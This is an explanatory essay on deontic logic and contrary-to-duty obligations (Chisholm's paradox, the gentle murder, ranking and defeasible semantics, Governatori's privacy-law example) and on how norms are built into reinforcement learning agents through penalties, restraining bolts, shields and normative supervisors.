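# Deontic logic, contrary-to-duty obligations and normative supervisors for learning agents

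## Obligations, learning agents and temporal logic: the basics

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. The name comes from the Greek *deon*, meaning "that which is binding", and the modern subject dates from a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Philosophers and computer scientists have since built many rival systems and still agree on few of them. Reinforcement learning trains software agents by reward and punishment. The agent tries actions, receives a number for each, and gradually settles on the behaviour that brings the most reward. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to combine the two so that an agent trained for a task also follows explicit legal, moral or social rules.

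An agent needs guidance after it breaks a norm as well as before, as a small game in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) shows. A merchant must cross a forest, gathering wood and ore on the way to a market, and bandits attack in certain cells. One norm forbids the merchant to enter a dangerous area, and another requires it, if it is in one, to negotiate by handing over its goods. The only way out of the merchant's home area leads through danger, so a merchant that sets out has already broken the prohibition by the time the duty to negotiate applies. A method that only sorts behaviour into compliant and non-compliant cannot guide the merchant from that point.

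### Obligations, permissions and what counts as what

Most deontic logics take obligation as the basic notion and define the others from it. A conditional obligation O(p|q) means that p is obligatory when q holds. For example, O(lock|night) is the duty to lock the door at night. If it is night, the unconditional obligation O(lock) follows, and logicians call this step factual detachment. A prohibition F(p|q) is an obligation that p be false, or O(¬p|q), where ¬ means "not". Logicians write unconditional norms with ⊤ (always true) as the condition, so the merchant's ban on dangerous areas becomes F(danger|⊤).

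Permission can be weak or strong. An act is weakly permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. A strong permission is explicit and makes an exception to an obligation or prohibition that would otherwise apply. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) works through an example from traffic law, in which drivers may not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe.

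Applying those two rules requires further rules. Turning right has to count as proceeding, or the permission would not be an exception to anything, and "safe" needs a definition, perhaps a rule that moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. Rules of the form "in context C, X counts as Y" are constitutive norms, which link concrete acts to the terms that obligations and prohibitions use. In the forest, unloading one's goods in a dangerous area counts as negotiating.

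A conditional obligation O(p|q) is violated at any moment when q is true and p is false. Detecting a violation can require inference when constitutive norms are involved. Suppose a hospital forbids violating patient privacy and an agent opens file X. These two facts don't imply a violation until we add the constitutive norm that opening file X counts as violating patient privacy. Permissions cannot be violated, so someone who may enter a room but stays outside has broken no rule.

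Some norms also involve a deadline. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, distinguish punctual obligations, which require p at each moment when q holds, from two kinds that outlast their trigger. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep p true from the trigger until the deadline. An achievement obligation requires the agent to make p true at least once before the deadline. (The 2023 dissertation uses "maintenance obligation" for what the later papers call punctual.)

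Norms can also conflict. Speeding is forbidden, but a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed, so the same act is both forbidden and obligatory. In other cases, two duties cannot both be met, as when someone has to be at work and at their mother's birthday party at the same time. A situation in which every available action violates some norm is called a normative deadlock. For this reason, a norm base, the set of norms an agent is subject to, often includes priorities among them.

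### How a norm differs from a safety constraint

Computer scientists have good tools for keeping a system away from specified bad events. They call a requirement that such an event never occur a safety property. A ban on driving into pedestrians could be a safety property or an ethical norm, and Neufeld considers safety restrictions a particular kind of norm. It is less clear whether tools built for safety can handle norms in general. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), Guido Governatori accepted that temporal logic, the usual language for safety properties, can model the behaviour of agents, but he questioned whether it can represent their obligations in a conceptually sound way.

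There are three reasons for the doubt. The most basic is that norms define ideal rather than actual behaviour (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, 2025). Breaking a norm does not cancel it, so a merchant standing among the bandits is still prohibited from being there and should still avoid the next dangerous area.

Norms also have exceptions. These are the least serious obstacle, because one can often write them into the norm's condition. For example, a general duty to do p, with permission not to when q holds, becomes O(p|¬q). Doing this for a whole traffic code would be tedious but not impossible, as Neufeld and colleagues concede in their paper on the merchant.

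Norms that come into force when another norm is violated cause far more trouble. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives an example. An agent ought to ensure that the medicine cabinet is full; if it is not full, the agent ought to ensure that an order is placed next. The duty to order is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the duty to keep the cabinet full is its primary obligation. Logicians have struggled for decades to formalize such pairs, and two of the best-known puzzles in deontic logic, Chisholm's paradox and the gentle murder, arise from them.

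### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states S; the actions A(s) available in each state s; a function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a leads from s to s′; and a reward R(s, a), the number the agent receives for performing a in s. A policy π assigns an action to each state, though in some methods it assigns probabilities to actions instead.

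A good policy collects a large total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its full amount, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a sale worth 100 points ten steps from now adds about 35 points to the value of the present state.

Q-learning is a common way to find a good policy without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the discounted total that the agent will collect if it performs a in s and chooses the best actions from then on. After each move from s to s′, the agent corrects the entry:

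Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The expression in square brackets is the new estimate minus the old one, where the new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α is the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old estimate at each update.

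Suppose the merchant's entry for "go east" in some cell is 10, going east earns 5 points, and the best entry in the next cell is 20. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23. This is 13 more than the current entry, so with α = 0.1 the entry rises by 1.3 to 11.3. If the same thing happens again, it rises to 12.47, and further repeats move it closer to 23. During training the agent usually takes some random actions, so that it also learns about moves that look poor at first. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can estimate the values instead.

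The simplest way to add a norm is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent violates it. If the cell to the east is dangerous and entering it carries a penalty of 50 points, the fresh estimate in the example drops to −27, and the entry falls from 10 to 6.3 instead of rising. After enough repetitions, the merchant will take another route, provided that one exists and the goods beyond the bandits are not worth more than the penalty.

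Early work on "ethical" reinforcement learning mostly left the designer to decide which states and actions to penalise, and how heavily. Neufeld objects that nobody could list every combination of state and action that breaks rules as intricate as traffic law, because whether an act is an offence depends on definitions, exceptions and other norms.

The reward R(s, a) is also limited because it is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened before. Suppose the norm is "once you have left home, reach the market before sunset", and two merchants are on the same forest path with empty bags as the sun goes down. One is walking back from the market, while the other never got there. Their current states are identical, so a Markov reward must assign them the same value for the same action, even though only one of them has violated the norm.

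The penalty can distinguish them only if it depends on the history or the state records the relevant part of that history. In this case, one extra entry is enough, recording whether the trip to market is still outstanding. Temporal logic provides a systematic way to work out what the agent needs to remember for an arbitrary norm.

### Runs, formulas and automata

Linear temporal logic describes sequences of states. Each state carries labels for simple facts that hold there, such as "home" or "sundown". Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, acknowledge that it would be a strong assumption in many real settings that such labels are already available, since they might have to come from something like object detection in camera images. The logic adds four temporal operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".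 □p means p holds now and at every later moment, and ◇p means p holds now or at some later moment. "Next p" means p holds in the following state. "p until q" means q holds at some point and p holds at every moment before it.

Here are two short runs through the forest, with one label per step to keep things simple.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early merchant | home | forest | danger | market | sundown |
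| Late merchant | home | forest | danger | sundown | market |

Both runs satisfy ◇market, and both satisfy "next forest" at step 0. The formula "¬sundown until market" is true of the early merchant's run and false of the late one's. Neither run satisfies □¬danger, because the merchant enters a dangerous area at step 2. No later step can make the formula true of the whole run, whether the merchant hands over the goods or fights.

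Formulas can describe norms from either side. For a punctual obligation O(p|q), the formula □(q → p) is true of exactly those runs in which the agent never violates the obligation, which makes it a compliance specification. Its negation ◇(q ∧ ¬p), where ∧ stands for "and", becomes true when a violation occurs and is a violation specification. The market norm is an achievement obligation, and its violation specification is

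◇(home ∧ (¬market until sundown))

The formula means that at some point the merchant is at home, and from then on does not visit the market before the sun sets. This is true of the late merchant's run but not the early merchant's, because the early merchant visits the market at step 3, before sunset.

Software can turn such a formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run one step at a time and changes state according to fixed rules. Some states are accepting, and the automaton ends a finite run in one of them exactly when the run satisfies the formula. The automaton for the market norm needs only three states, "idle", "pending" and "violated", with "violated" as the accepting state. It starts in "idle" and moves to "pending" when it reads "home". From there, "market" takes it back to "idle", and "sundown" takes it to "violated". On the late merchant's run, it moves to "pending" at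 step 0, stays there through the forest and the dangerous area, and reaches "violated" at step 3.

This gives the learner the memory it lacked. At sunset on the forest path, the automaton is in "idle" if the merchant has been to market and moves to "violated" if not, so a penalty that depends on both the automaton's state and the merchant's surroundings can differ between the two cases. Neufeld and colleagues build their restraining bolts, which punish violations during training, on this combination of automaton and decision process.

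Safety engineers also use temporal formulas without changing the reward. In shielding, a program uses a simplified model of the environment to calculate, for each state and action, the probability that the agent will eventually violate a safety formula. The shield blocks actions for which this probability is high, either by offering the agent only safe actions or by replacing an unsafe choice after the agent makes it. The normative supervisor, a module that the Vienna group first tested on Pac-Man, also removes actions before the agent chooses, but it uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations with exceptions. The difference matters in the forest, where a shield for □¬danger can steer the merchant around bandits if there is a way around. Once the merchant is among the bandits, the shield cannot rank handing over the goods above fighting, because the formula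 is false in either case.

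## Chisholm's paradox and the gentle murder

Logicians met the merchant's problem long before anyone trained an agent to avoid bandits. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who neglects one duty and thereby acquires another, and showed that the deontic logic of the time could not represent his situation. The example, which opens the discussion of conditional duties in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), consists of four sentences:

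1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he lets them know he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

Sentence 1 states Jones's primary obligation, and sentence 3 states a contrary-to-duty obligation. The story is ordinary. If Jones is going to stay at home, telling his neighbours that he is coming would mislead them, when they might otherwise look for help elsewhere.

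The four formulas that formalize the story must be consistent, because the story could happen. None of them may follow from the others, because each sentence of the story adds information.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic: O(p), "it is obligatory that p". The operator applies to a single sentence, so the logic has no O(p|q), and we have to build conditional duties out of O and the ordinary "if … then", written →. The formula p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, which makes it true whenever p is false. Three principles govern the operator:

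- **Axiom K:** O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, its "then" part is obligatory too.
- **Axiom D:** O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem of the logic, so is O(p).

Logicians usually justify these principles with possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be. Relative to each world, some worlds are ideal, and O(p) is true when p is true in all of them. Axiom K is valid because q is true in any ideal world where p → q and p are both true. Axiom D is valid because there is always at least one ideal world, and p and ¬p cannot both be true in it. Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, an odd result that most logicians accept as a convenience.

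Necessitation and axiom K together yield the closure rule: if p → q is a theorem, then so is O(p) → O(q). Necessitation turns the theorem p → q into O(p → q), and O(p) → O(q) then follows by axiom K. Informally, anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it logically implies.

### Deriving the contradiction

The most natural translation follows the wording, which puts "ought" before the whole conditional in sentence 2 and after the "if" clause in sentence 3.

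| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(go) | sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(go → tell) | sentence 2 |
| 3 | ¬go → O(¬tell) | sentence 3 |
| 4 | ¬go | sentence 4 |
| 5 | O(go) → O(tell) | line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | O(tell) | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(¬tell) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O(¬tell) | line 6 and axiom D |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, so this translation fails the demand for consistency.

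Dropping axiom D, which rules out the genuine moral dilemmas some philosophers believe in, would not solve the problem. Lines 6 and 7 would remain, although Jones is not in a dilemma. The two lines also imply, even without axiom D, that everything is obligatory. The formula tell → (¬tell → p) is a logical truth for any p, so necessitation and axiom K lead from O(tell) and O(¬tell) to O(p). Jones would be obliged both to burn down his neighbours' house and not to burn it down.

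The other option is to move the "ought". There are two places for it in each conditional and hence four translations:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(go → tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | contradiction |
| O(go → tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| go → O(tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| go → O(tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | sentences 2 and 3 are both redundant |

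Suppose we write sentence 3 as O(¬go → ¬tell). The formula go → (¬go → ¬tell) is a logical truth, so by the closure rule O(go) implies O(¬go → ¬tell). By the same reasoning O(go) also implies O(¬go → tell). Under this translation, then, Jones ought to tell if he stays at home and also ought not to tell if he stays at home, so the translation gives him no guidance.

Writing sentence 2 as go → O(tell) is no better. Jones does not go, so the "if" part is false, and both this formula and go → O(¬tell) are automatically true.

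Standard deontic logic fails here because its semantics divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal and makes no distinctions among the non-ideal ones. Sentence 3 is about worlds in which Jones has already done wrong, and it requires ranking some of these above others. The computer scientists Prakken and Sergot trace the problem to this missing ranking in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, and the shield in the merchant's forest failed for the same reason.

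### Two kinds of detachment

Suppose we give up building conditional duties from → and write them as O(p|q) again. We then have to decide when a conditional duty yields an unconditional one, and there are two candidate rules:

- **Factual detachment:** from q and O(p|q), infer O(p).
- **Deontic detachment:** from O(q) and O(p|q), infer O(p).

Factual detachment derives a duty from a conditional duty and the fact that its condition holds. For example, if the door ought to be locked when night falls, and night has fallen, then the door ought to be locked. In deontic detachment, the condition only ought to hold. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours, and if he goes he ought to tell them he is coming, so he ought to tell them.

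The contradiction in Chisholm's story depends on both detachment rules. Line 6, the duty to tell, comes from deontic detachment, and line 7, the duty not to tell, comes from factual detachment. No consistent logic can keep axiom D and accept both rules without restriction, and deontic logicians fall into two camps over which rule to keep.

The factual camp replaces → with a stronger conditional, usually one that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis made famous. On their account, "if p, then q" is true when q holds in the p-worlds most similar to the actual one. Jones's staying at home is then no longer enough to make "if he goes, he ought to tell" true, so sentence 2 is not redundant. Since Jones does not go, his duty to tell never detaches, so the contradiction does not arise. The camp reads sentence 2 as describing what Jones should do in ideal circumstances rather than in his actual ones.

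Defenders of deontic detachment object that Jones cannot escape one duty by neglecting another. If he must go, and must tell his neighbours he is coming if he goes, then he must tell them. The fact that he won't go doesn't cancel his duty to tell them, just as it doesn't cancel his duty to go.

Keeping factual detachment creates another problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) illustrates with a promise. You promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday. You ought to keep the promise, and if you don't, you ought to apologise when you see her on Saturday. You don't keep it. By factual detachment you ought to apologise, and you still ought to keep the promise. In standard deontic logic, and in many of its extensions, two duties always combine into one, so you ought to *keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it*. Logicians call this the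 pragmatic oddity. The conclusion is consistent, but nobody would draw it from the story. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, block it by letting two obligations combine only if neither depends on the violation of the other.

### The gentle murder

James Forrester published a shorter and harder puzzle in 1984. The law forbids Smith to murder Jones, but it also provides that if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently. Smith murders Jones. The derivation below uses "gentle" as short for "Smith murders Jones gently".

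| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(¬murder) | the law |
| 2 | murder → O(gentle) | the law |
| 3 | murder | fact |
| 4 | O(gentle) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | O(gentle) → O(murder) | closure rule, since a gentle murder is a murder |
| 6 | O(murder) | lines 4 and 5 |

By axiom D, line 6 contradicts line 1. Smith's own crime has produced a duty to commit it.

This derivation doesn't use deontic detachment, so giving up that rule doesn't block it. The puzzle is therefore harder for the factual camp than Chisholm's paradox is. They could try to treat the ban on murder as merely "ideal" once Smith is going to kill, but the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this is hard to accept. If Smith can still avoid the murder, he can also avoid the gentle murder, and it seems strange that the mere fact that he will do something horrible should oblige him to do something slightly less horrible.

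Several philosophers replied that the contradiction rests on an ambiguity in the scope of "ought", meaning how much of the sentence it governs. *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”* (1986) applies "obligatory" to the whole conditional in the second rule: O(murder → gentle). Standard deontic logic cannot derive O(gentle) from this formula and the fact of the murder. But, like one of the failed translations of Chisholm's sentences, the formula is redundant because it already follows from O(¬murder), which also implies O(murder → ¬gentle).

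Sinnott-Armstrong (1985), in *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder*, gave a better-known version of the scope reply. One can spell it out with the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of adverbs, which treats "Smith murders Jones gently" as a claim about an event: there is an event that is a murder of Jones by Smith, and it is gentle. "Smith ought to murder Jones gently" then has two readings:

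- It ought to be the case that there is an event that is a murder and is gentle.
- There is an event that is a murder, and it ought to be the case that this event is gentle.

Only the first reading implies that there ought to be a murder. Anyone who tells a murderer to be gentle presumably means the second, which takes the murder as given and applies the "ought" only to how it is done.

This is a good account of what the English sentence means, but it leaves much of the problem unsolved. Chisholm's story has no adverb to separate out, since telling the neighbours is not a way of going to them. And under the semantics of standard deontic logic, the second reading requires the event to be gentle in every ideal world. There are no murders in those worlds, so the "ought" is about a gentle event that isn't a murder. To say that a gentle murder is less bad than a brutal one, we still need to compare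 worlds in which Smith kills.

Forrester concluded that we should give up the closure rule. Ross's paradox is an independent reason to doubt the rule, which implies that anyone with a duty to mail a letter has a duty to mail it or burn it. Prakken and Sergot nevertheless want to keep at least a restricted form of the rule, because someone told not to kill must be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling. An agent that could not draw such inferences would need a separate prohibition for every method of killing.

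### Ranking the outcomes

In 1969 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson replaced the division into ideal and non-ideal worlds with a ranking from better to worse. O(p|q) is true when p holds in all the best of the worlds where q holds. An unconditional obligation, O(p) or O(p|⊤), is therefore true when p holds in all the best worlds overall. Hansson regarded conditional obligations of this kind as "secondary, reparational obligations", a phrase that Prakken and Sergot quote. David Lewis later developed the approach.

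Chisholm's story has four possible outcomes, and we can rank them like this:

| Rank | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Jones goes and tells |
| 2 | Jones goes and does not tell |
| 3 | Jones stays and does not tell |
| 4 (worst) | Jones stays and tells |

Sentence 1, O(go|⊤), is true because Jones goes in the best outcome. Sentence 2, O(tell|go), is true because, of the two outcomes in which he goes, the one in which he also tells is better. Sentence 3, O(¬tell|¬go), is true because staying without announcing a visit ranks above staying and announcing one. Sentence 4 is true if the actual world is one of the two lowest-ranked outcomes. The four sentences are therefore consistent.

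The four sentences are also independent. Swapping ranks 3 and 4 makes only sentence 3 false, and swapping ranks 1 and 2 makes only sentence 2 false. Moving "stays and does not tell" to the top makes only sentence 1 false, and placing the actual world in one of the top two ranks makes only sentence 4 false. Hansson's semantics thus meets both demands at once, which standard deontic logic could not do.

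The gentle murder works the same way. Not murdering ranks above murdering gently, which ranks above murdering brutally. O(¬murder|⊤) and O(gentle|murder) are both true, and no duty to murder follows. The merchant's norms also fit, since staying out of danger ranks first, handing over the goods once among the bandits ranks second, and fighting ranks third.

This approach invalidates factual detachment. Jones does not go, and O(¬tell|¬go) is true, but O(¬tell) is false because he tells his neighbours in the best outcome overall. Deontic detachment is valid, however, so Jones has an unconditional duty to tell them he is coming even though he stays at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks what the point of a conditional duty is if its condition can be met without any duty following.

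The usual answer is a restricted rule that lets us infer O(p) from O(p|q) if q is not only true but *settled*, meaning that nobody can now change it. Once Jones can no longer go, only the two lowest-ranked outcomes remain possible. In the better of these he does not tell, so he ought not to tell.

Limiting the ranking to the outcomes that are still possible makes sense, but it also makes O(¬go) true, because Jones stays at home in all of those outcomes and therefore in the best of them. As soon as the violation becomes irreversible, a duty to stay at home replaces the duty to go. To record that Jones did wrong, we must also keep the original ranking and compare his conduct with it.

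O(q|q) is also true for every possible q, since the best q-worlds are q-worlds. This makes "Given that you murder, you ought to murder" a law of logic, which critics have used against the whole approach. Prakken and Sergot reply that O(p|q) expresses a *contextual* duty, meaning what is best when people take q for granted, rather than a conditional duty in the everyday sense. Someone deciding how to kill treats the killing as settled, but this is only their point of view, and the ban on killing still binds them. On this reading, O(q|q) is trivial and creates no duty to murder.

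Prakken and Sergot object instead that Hansson's and Lewis's systems are too permissive. Suppose one rule forbids offering people cigarettes and another requires anyone who kills to offer the victim a cigarette first. There is no conflict in Hansson's semantics, because some ranking of worlds makes both rules true. Yet one could reasonably expect a legislator who regulates killings to respect the ban on offering cigarettes, which has nothing to do with killing and should still apply when someone kills. To capture this, the semantics would have to rank worlds with a violation by how closely they resemble the ideal ones. Prakken and Sergot tried to add such conditions and concluded that the standard tools of possible-worlds semantics were apparently not enough.

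### Dating the duties

Another repair is to specify when each duty is in force. Suppose the last bus to the neighbours' village leaves at noon. Until then Jones can still go, so he ought to go and to tell the neighbours he is coming. If he misses the bus, he can no longer go, so from then on he ought not to tell them that. The two duties about telling are never in force at the same time, so they don't contradict each other.

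The broken promise is an even clearer case. Until Friday you ought to help your friend and have nothing to apologise for, but from Friday night on you ought to apologise. The pragmatic oddity disappears too, because you never have a duty to keep the promise and a duty to apologise for breaking it at the same time.

Attaching times to the obligations helps less if Jones has to telephone at eleven, when he could still catch the bus but knows that he will not go. If Chisholm's third sentence applies only once his absence is settled, Jones still has a duty at eleven to say that he is coming, although that sentence was surely meant to forbid such a call.

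Attaching times to obligations does not help when the violation and the secondary duty coincide. Smith's act of murder violates the ban and, at the same time, either fulfils or violates the duty to be gentle. Before the act he can still refrain, and afterwards it is too late to be gentle, so there is no interval in which the ban has lapsed and the secondary duty applies.

The same problem arises for rules about states of affairs, not only for duties about actions such as murder. Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, use the example of regulations for a holiday cottage. The cottage must not have a fence, but any fence it does have must be white. As long as a white fence stands, the owner is violating the first rule and complying with the second. Chisholm's story also has a timeless version, in which a dog and a warning sign can be present together for years. There must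 be no dog; if there is no dog, there must be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there must be a warning sign.

The fence example also refutes a proposal to treat the circumstances of a duty as states of affairs and its content as an act, since both are states in that example. In the murder example, both are acts. We should not expect linear temporal logic to solve the problem merely because it orders events in time. Governatori bases his doubts about it on a privacy law with this same structure of violation and remedy.

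### Exceptions are not violations

A third repair comes from research on defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds only until a stronger argument defeats it. We usually deal with competing duties this way. Suppose you have promised to visit a friend for tea, and then your mother falls ill and needs you to do her shopping. The promise is a reason to visit your friend, but the duty to help your mother outweighs it, so, all things considered, you ought to do the shopping.

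One could treat the gentle murder in the same way. If Smith murders Jones, the specific rule about gentleness defeats the general ban on murder, so the logic no longer derives O(¬murder) and O(gentle) cannot contradict it. Some researchers in the 1990s proposed keeping contrary-to-duty norms consistent by blocking the primary obligation.

But then Smith has not violated the ban, because it no longer applies to him. Prakken and Sergot show what is wrong with this by adding a third rule to the cottage regulations, which says that there may be a fence if the cottage is by the sea. This rule is a strong permission and a real exception to the ban, unlike the white-fence rule.

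| Cottage | Fence | "No fence" | "If a fence, then white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | none | complied with | not triggered |
| Inland | white | violated | complied with |
| Inland | green | violated | violated |
| By the sea | any colour | does not apply | does not apply |

The owner of a white fence inland has violated the ban on fences and must pay any fine for having one, whereas the owner of a seaside fence has done nothing wrong. If the white-fence rule defeated the ban as the seaside rule does, both owners would be in the same legal position, and the regulation would instead permit any white fence.

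The last cell of the table depends on interpretation, because the rules do not literally exempt seaside fences from being white. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) encode this and other puzzles in a form of logic programming. They argue that the duty to have a white fence exists only to make up for a violation, so it lapses where a fence is allowed. This seems right, and it means that an exception to the primary obligation can also cancel the secondary one.

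Unlike the duties to your friend and your mother, the ban on murder and the duty to be gentle don't need to be weighed against each other. Both apply to the murderer, who can be punished for the murder however gently he committed it. The distinction matters when training an agent, because a designer who counts or penalizes violations would record none against an inland owner if his white fence were treated as "defeating" the ban on fences.

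Daniel Bonevac's subtler defeasible proposal keeps the primary obligation and gives factual detachment precedence over deontic detachment. In the example of the broken promise, his logic retains the duty to keep the promise and derives the duty to apologise. It does not derive the duty *not* to apologise, which you would have had if you had kept the promise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this duty, too, looks violated rather than defeated when you apologise. This objection is weaker than the one about the fence, since few people would blame you for apologising.

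Defeasible rules are still useful for representing norms in general. They handle the seaside exception very well, while standard deontic logic cannot handle it at all. The mistake is to use the same mechanism for violations. Governatori and Rotolo even address the pragmatic oddity in defeasible deontic logic, the logic that the normative supervisor uses.

### What logicians still disagree about

Almost everyone now accepts that Chisholm was right about standard deontic logic. The 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as virtually universal opinion that no combination of a one-place "ought" and → can express sentence 3. Philosophers still disagree about what to use instead, and remain divided over detachment. Defenders of factual detachment have to explain how an avoidable crime can create a duty to commit a milder version of it, while defenders of deontic detachment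 have to explain why O(p|q), which looks like a conditional containing an "ought", is really a single indivisible expression.

The Internet Encyclopedia sorts the proposed solutions into five families and says that different versions of the paradox might need different ones. That seems likely, since dates work well for the broken promise but badly for the fence. Others want a single treatment. In 2002, the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones listed requirements for a solution. Besides consistency and independence, it should cover timeless cases, give both conditionals the same logical form, represent that a violation has occurred, and avoid the pragmatic oddity.

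Their own system meets the whole list by distinguishing two kinds of "ought". *Ideal* obligations depend on what is possible whatever the agent decides, while *actual* obligations depend on what is still possible given the agent's decisions. If you have decided to break your promise, you ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise.

The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this makes it too easy to get rid of a duty. You can still change your mind after deciding to break the promise, so the obligation to keep it should still guide your action. But if only irreversible facts count, someone determined to do wrong gets no advice on how to limit the damage until the wrong can no longer be avoided. The same problem arises for the merchant once it has planned a route through the forest. On Carmo and Jones's account, its actual obligation is to prepare to hand over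 its goods, and its obligation to pick a safer route is only ideal.

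## A privacy law written in temporal logic

The privacy law behind Governatori's doubts about temporal logic combines a contrary-to-duty obligation with a permission that depends on another permission. The law in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* is fictional, but he modelled it on Australian privacy legislation of 2012. It has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order authorising it.
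2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

The law defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap.

Suppose a company collects personal and medical information without a court order, realises that it had no right to the personal information, and destroys it unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information but doesn't permit it, since a permitted collection would need no excuse. The company therefore lacked the permission that section 3 requires, so it collected the medical information illegally. This conclusion is hard to dispute. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, in what he calls a "pseudo empirical"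 survey, and they all agreed.

| Court order | Conduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | any | compliant |
| No | collects nothing | compliant |
| No | collects only personal information and destroys it unread | weakly compliant |
| No | collects personal information and does not destroy it | violation |
| No | collects medical information | violation |

"Weakly compliant" means that the company broke a rule but made up for it in the way the law provides.

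### The run that the formulas misclassify

Linear temporal logic has no operator for "ought" or "may", so Governatori has to express them with temporal operators. A prohibition requires people to refrain at every moment while it is in force, which suggests □¬personal for the ban on collecting personal information. If "ought" becomes □, then weak permission, the absence of an obligation to refrain, becomes ¬□¬, or ◇. Permission to collect personal information is therefore ◇personal.

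When there is a court order, the ban □¬personal contradicts the permission ◇personal, so Governatori limits the ban to cases without an order. The duty to destroy the data is harder to express. It should apply when the company collects information despite the ban, but □¬personal ∧ personal is a contradiction, because □¬personal implies that the company is not collecting now.

To avoid this problem, he adds a compensation operator, ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true of a run if φ holds throughout, or if φ fails at some moment and ψ holds then or later. It abbreviates □φ ∨ ◇(¬φ ∧ ◇ψ), so it stays within temporal logic.

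The company in the example never has a court order. It collects both kinds of information at step 0, destroys the personal information at step 1, and does nothing relevant afterwards. Governatori's four formulas are all true of this run:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) | without an order, do not collect personal information; failing that, destroy it | the company destroys it at step 1 |
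| order → ◇personal | with an order, one may collect personal information | there is no order |
| □¬personal → □¬medical | if personal information is off limits, so is medical information | the company collects personal information, so the "if" part is false |
| ◇personal → ◇medical | if one may collect personal information, one may collect medical information | the company collects both |

They remain true at every later step, so the formalization classifies the run as compliant, although the company collected the medical information illegally. The error comes from □¬personal → □¬medical. Its "if" part is supposed to mean that the company has no right to collect personal information, but it means that the company never does. When the company breaks the first ban, the "if" part becomes false and the second ban no longer applies.

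Innocent conduct can also violate the formulas. A company that obtains a court order and never uses it makes order → ◇personal false, although it is not obliged to use the permission. A company that illegally collects personal information, destroys it and never collects medical records makes ◇personal → ◇medical false, and collecting medical records would make the formula true.

### The compensation operator

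Governatori adapted ⊗ from earlier work. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced it for a logic of rules, where A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory and that B makes up for a violation of A. One can read it as "do A, failing that B". Their system merges a primary obligation and its contrary-to-duty obligation into a single norm. Suppose that parking downtown is forbidden at weekends, and that anyone who parks there at a weekend must pay a fine. The merged norm is:

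weekend ⇒ ¬park ⊗ fine

Chains can be longer, with a larger fine for people who don't pay the first one, for example.

The order of a chain matters, so an ordinary "or" can't replace it. A driver who stays away and a driver who parks and pays both satisfy "don't park or pay a fine", but the "or" doesn't express that staying away is better. Writing the second part as a conditional doesn't help, because A ∨ (¬A → B) is logically equivalent to A ∨ B.

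Governatori and Rotolo describe a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception. On their account the primary obligation stays in force, so an inland white fence is not treated like a permitted seaside one. Someone who fulfils only the later part of the chain complies to a lesser degree.

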